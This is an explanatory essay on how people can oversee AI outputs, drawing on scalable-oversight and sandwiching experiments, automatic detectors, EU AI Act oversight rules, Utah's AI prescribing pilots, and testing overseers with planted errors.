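Sometimes no specialist can judge the whole answer. For such cases, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using specialists' partial knowledge in the form of complementary labels, which rule out one wrong answer without giving the right one. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but be sure that it isn't heart disease.

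Suppose every question has four possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, with each equally likely. A wrong AI answer then has a one in three chance of being ruled out. If specialists rule out 5% of the AI's answers, its error rate is about 15%. This estimate is useful for deciding whether to use a system at all, but two-thirds of the individual errors remain unidentified. The estimate will also be too low if specialists tend to rule out only the most absurd options, which a good system rarely chooses.

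### People with an automatic detector

Detectors can help by raising the share of AI-made pictures among those that people review. An imaginary detector that catches 95% of AI-made pictures and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones would flag 194 of the 10,000 pictures above, and 95 of those would be AI-made. A person with the experienced judges' rates who reviewed only the flagged pictures would label 69 of the AI-made pictures and about 18 of the genuine ones as fake. About 80% of the final warnings would be right, compared with 4% for the person alone. However, the reviewer would release 26 fakes that the detector had caught. The calculation assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to suspect the genuine pictures that the detector flagged than other genuine pictures.

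Showing the detector's answer beside every picture may help much less. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, tested 1,560 people, mostly on faces from six GANs. Each person judged 18 faces alone and then 18 with some form of AI help. Without help, people were right about 56% of the time. Heat maps of the areas that had influenced the detector did not improve their accuracy.

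Boyd and colleagues then gave two groups of 50 people made-up verdicts and presented them as coming from an AI. The verdicts were right 90% of the time for one group and 10% for the other. The researchers told neither group how accurate the verdicts were. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and rate of agreement with the AI.

| Detector's accuracy | People's accuracy | When the detector was right | When the detector was wrong |
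|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 64% | 52% |
| 10% | 57% | 71% | 55% |

Wrong verdicts did little damage because people paid little attention to the detector. For the same reason, they gained little from an accurate detector, scoring 63% when copying it would have scored 90%. Truthfully telling people that the detector was 90% accurate raised their score only to 65%. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms made the opposite mistake. An organisation can't assume that its staff will trust a detector too much or too little, so it should measure how they respond to both right and wrong verdicts.

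Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had better results by dividing the work between AI and people. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those ratings that agreed. They accepted the AI's rating when confidence was above 62% and gave the remaining 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority rating from people was right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%.

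Showing people the AI's search results and quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies people were right on about 85% of the sentences they judged. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely on it too much. As people gained practice, the quotations stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. The design also gives people no chance to correct the AI's confident mistakes, because they never see them.

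### Checks that need little personal judgement

Some answers can be checked without human judgment. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks every step against the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or on how persuasive it sounds.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose a company asks for proof that a program sorts lists, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement. The statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Noticing the omission takes knowledge of the subject, but reading one statement is much less work than reading a 200-page proof.

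Provenance records do something similar for pictures. A camera can attach a cryptographic signature to a photograph when it is taken, which software can later use to confirm that the file hasn't changed. A valid signature is strong evidence of where a file came from, though a signed photograph of a screen can still show a fake. People can infer little from a missing signature, because most cameras don't add one and a screenshot removes it. Provenance records therefore reduce the number of pictures that need human judgement, but they don't replace that judgement.

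Many useful checks are even simpler. An overseer can find out whether a cited paper exists by searching for it, and Network Rail checked the Lancaster bridge by sending people to look at it. When such a simple check is available, requiring it in the job description matters much more than the overseer's ability to sense that something is wrong.

### Sandwiching

Overseers will increasingly have to check systems that know more than they do. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to study this problem in advance. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-specialists but less reliable than specialists. The non-specialists try to get good answers from the model without help from the specialists, who evaluate the results only at the end. If the non-specialists come close to the specialists' standard, their method might also work on tasks where no specialist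 is good enough to check the answers.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified oversight experiment that used existing answer keys instead of live specialists. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions from specialised exams while chatting with a language model that was often wrong. Another group answered questions about 5,000-word stories with five minutes for each, too little time to read the story.

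| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Specialists or unhurried readers (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The teams closed roughly 40% of the gap between the model's performance and the expert standard. They were also overconfident. When the participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. The expert standard for the exam questions is a guess at how a committee would do, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

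These averages leave out one participant from each group of five. Working alone, those two people scored 84% and 89%, well above the model, and Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Someone hiring an overseer would want people like them, but they seem to have had a talent for trivia and speed-reading, which would be hard to identify from a CV.

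A later experiment was less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model, GPT-3.5, was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly before talking to it and 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

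In the published counts, participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong but ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576 it had got right, which accounts for the loss. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model itself switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participants' checking contributed little. In 40 cases, people drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies.

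Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but had no clear effect on accuracy overall. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident even in the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the exam data from Bowman and colleagues. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. One explanation is that people answered the questions they already knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Longer conversations may also have been about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove this. If that explanation is right, much of the teams' success came from knowledge the model lacked, and that advantage shrinks as models improve. The models in both experiments are now old. *Confirmation bias* also cites Vaccaro and colleagues'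 review of 106 experiments, in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When people alone did better than the AI alone, teams tended to do better than either.

More recent experiments include specialists again. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users who don't know enough about software development guide a model towards what they want, and an expert who took no part judges how well the final document matches their intentions. This resembles ordinary work more than a multiple-choice exam does, because users often can't say at the start exactly what they need.

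### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

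Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support. Authority is easy to overlook, but a junior employee who spots a wrong decision and needs two managers' permission to reverse it cannot oversee the system effectively.

Some systems identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match from such a system separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Like combining votes, this can reduce errors, provided the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

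Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems of every kind, and the 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wordings side by side. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. AI Campus welcomes the change as pragmatic in *EU AI Act* (2026) and stresses that the duty remains mandatory. The European Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

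The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, including the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26. The date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

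The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. An employee could have all of this and still miss a wrong dose, just as physicians with AI training missed errors in ChatGPT's advice. Article 26 is more relevant because it requires competence for the particular job, but it sets no test or minimum score. A deployer could satisfy an inspector with certificates of attendance without finding out how many errors its overseers catch.

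### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how specialist oversight can loosen as an AI system builds up a track record. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using an AI to prescribe creams and other topical treatments to adults with acne. The one-year pilot covers only mild to moderate cases, and other cases go to a doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone.

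ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the stages:

| Stage | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

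To move to the next stage, the system must agree with physicians in 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must give written approval. These conditions are sensible, but small samples limit what they can establish. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 0.6% if none of 500 did.

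The physicians are approving prescriptions that the AI has already written, so a high agreement rate could mean that the prescriptions are good or that the physicians accept them too readily. Having two physicians reduces the effect of one person's carelessness, but both see the same suggestion. A stricter measure would compare the AI's prescription with what a physician would have written after seeing only the patient's answers and pictures.

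The 10% sample suits faults that recur. A random sample has a 90% chance of missing a mistake that affects one patient, but only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing every case of a fault that affects 30. The physician would still have to recognise the fault in a sampled case. The extra review of side effects helps with mistakes that cause visible harm, but does little for a patient who gets a useless cream and gives up.

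An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Results from the first five months suggest the AI generally agreed with physicians. However, the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. The state's AI office has since started an independent review.

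In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state's AI office to suspend the Doctronic pilot, arguing that the board was best placed to judge it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state did not suspend it. The board's members know far more about safe prescribing than AI policy staff do, but finding out whether they would catch more of this system's mistakes requires evidence beyond either side's credentials.

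### Qualifications and what they miss

There is a good case for rules on competence. Outsiders with unrestricted web access did far worse than specialists on hard science questions, so a rule that lets only radiologists sign off on scans excludes many people who could not do the job. A qualification is also easy to check, hard to fake and tied to a professional body that can punish negligence. Without such a rule, a company under pressure to save money could give the task to whoever is available.

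A qualification doesn't measure how many errors its holder will catch. Wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Years of experience also did not predict how well radiologists recognised fake X-rays, so a hospital that used seniority to choose someone to look for fakes would do no better than choosing at random.

Formal oversight can also do harm if it leads everyone else to stop checking. *READY or Not* (2026) cites evidence that mandatory human oversight gives false assurance when the reviewers can't do the checking. It proposes evaluating the AI, the people and the rules for involving them as one configuration, and reporting how reliable that configuration is and how much human work it takes. How well one person catches errors can also depend on the configuration. A doctor who catches most errors when the system presents a single diagnosis may catch few when it presents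 a ranked list.

The sensible compromise is to screen applicants by their qualifications and then hire by test score. Most of the expert readers of AI-written articles qualified in much this way.

### Testing overseers with planted errors

An organisation can directly measure how well an overseer detects errors by planting some in their ordinary work. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals that the weapon was not real.

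For the Utah pilot, the company could add invented patients to the physicians' queue. One might be prescribed a retinoid cream, which doctors usually avoid during pregnancy, after mentioning a pregnancy in the questionnaire. If physicians approved the prescription, the state would learn that a 95% rate of agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The software would have to remove every invented case before it reached a pharmacy.

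The test must also include correct outputs, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every planted error. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs the overseer objects to, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct ones. These two rates are used to calculate d', which measures how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from correct ones, and c, which measures their bias toward objecting or approving. An overseer with a low d' needs better knowledge or tools, or a different role. One with a good d' who approves too much may only need clearer instructions about when to object.

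Measuring how reliably an overseer catches errors takes many planted errors. An overseer who catches 16 of 20 has a hit rate of 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Someone would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that their true rate is above 90%. If one item in 100 has a planted error and the overseer reviews 50 items a day, that takes 58 working days. An entrance test can use a higher share of planted errors and be finished in an afternoon, but people look harder when they expect errors, so the score will probably overstate how many they would catch on the job.

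Planting many errors in everyday work causes a similar problem. If the AI is wrong once in 200 items and the organisation plants an error in one of every 20 items, the overseer will learn that errors are fairly common and become more suspicious. That may be desirable, since it keeps people alert, but the measured hit rate then holds only while the organisation keeps planting errors.

When overseers are tested with planted errors, the choice of errors matters most. Errors that a manager invents may be cruder than a model's own, and overseers may learn to recognise the manager's style. Real mistakes from the organisation's records are better, though these include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Developers could be especially useful because their tests show which errors a model tends to make, while subject specialists can confirm that each planted item is wrong and would matter. The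 planted errors need replacing whenever the model changes, since an overseer who caught the old model's errors may not catch the new ones.
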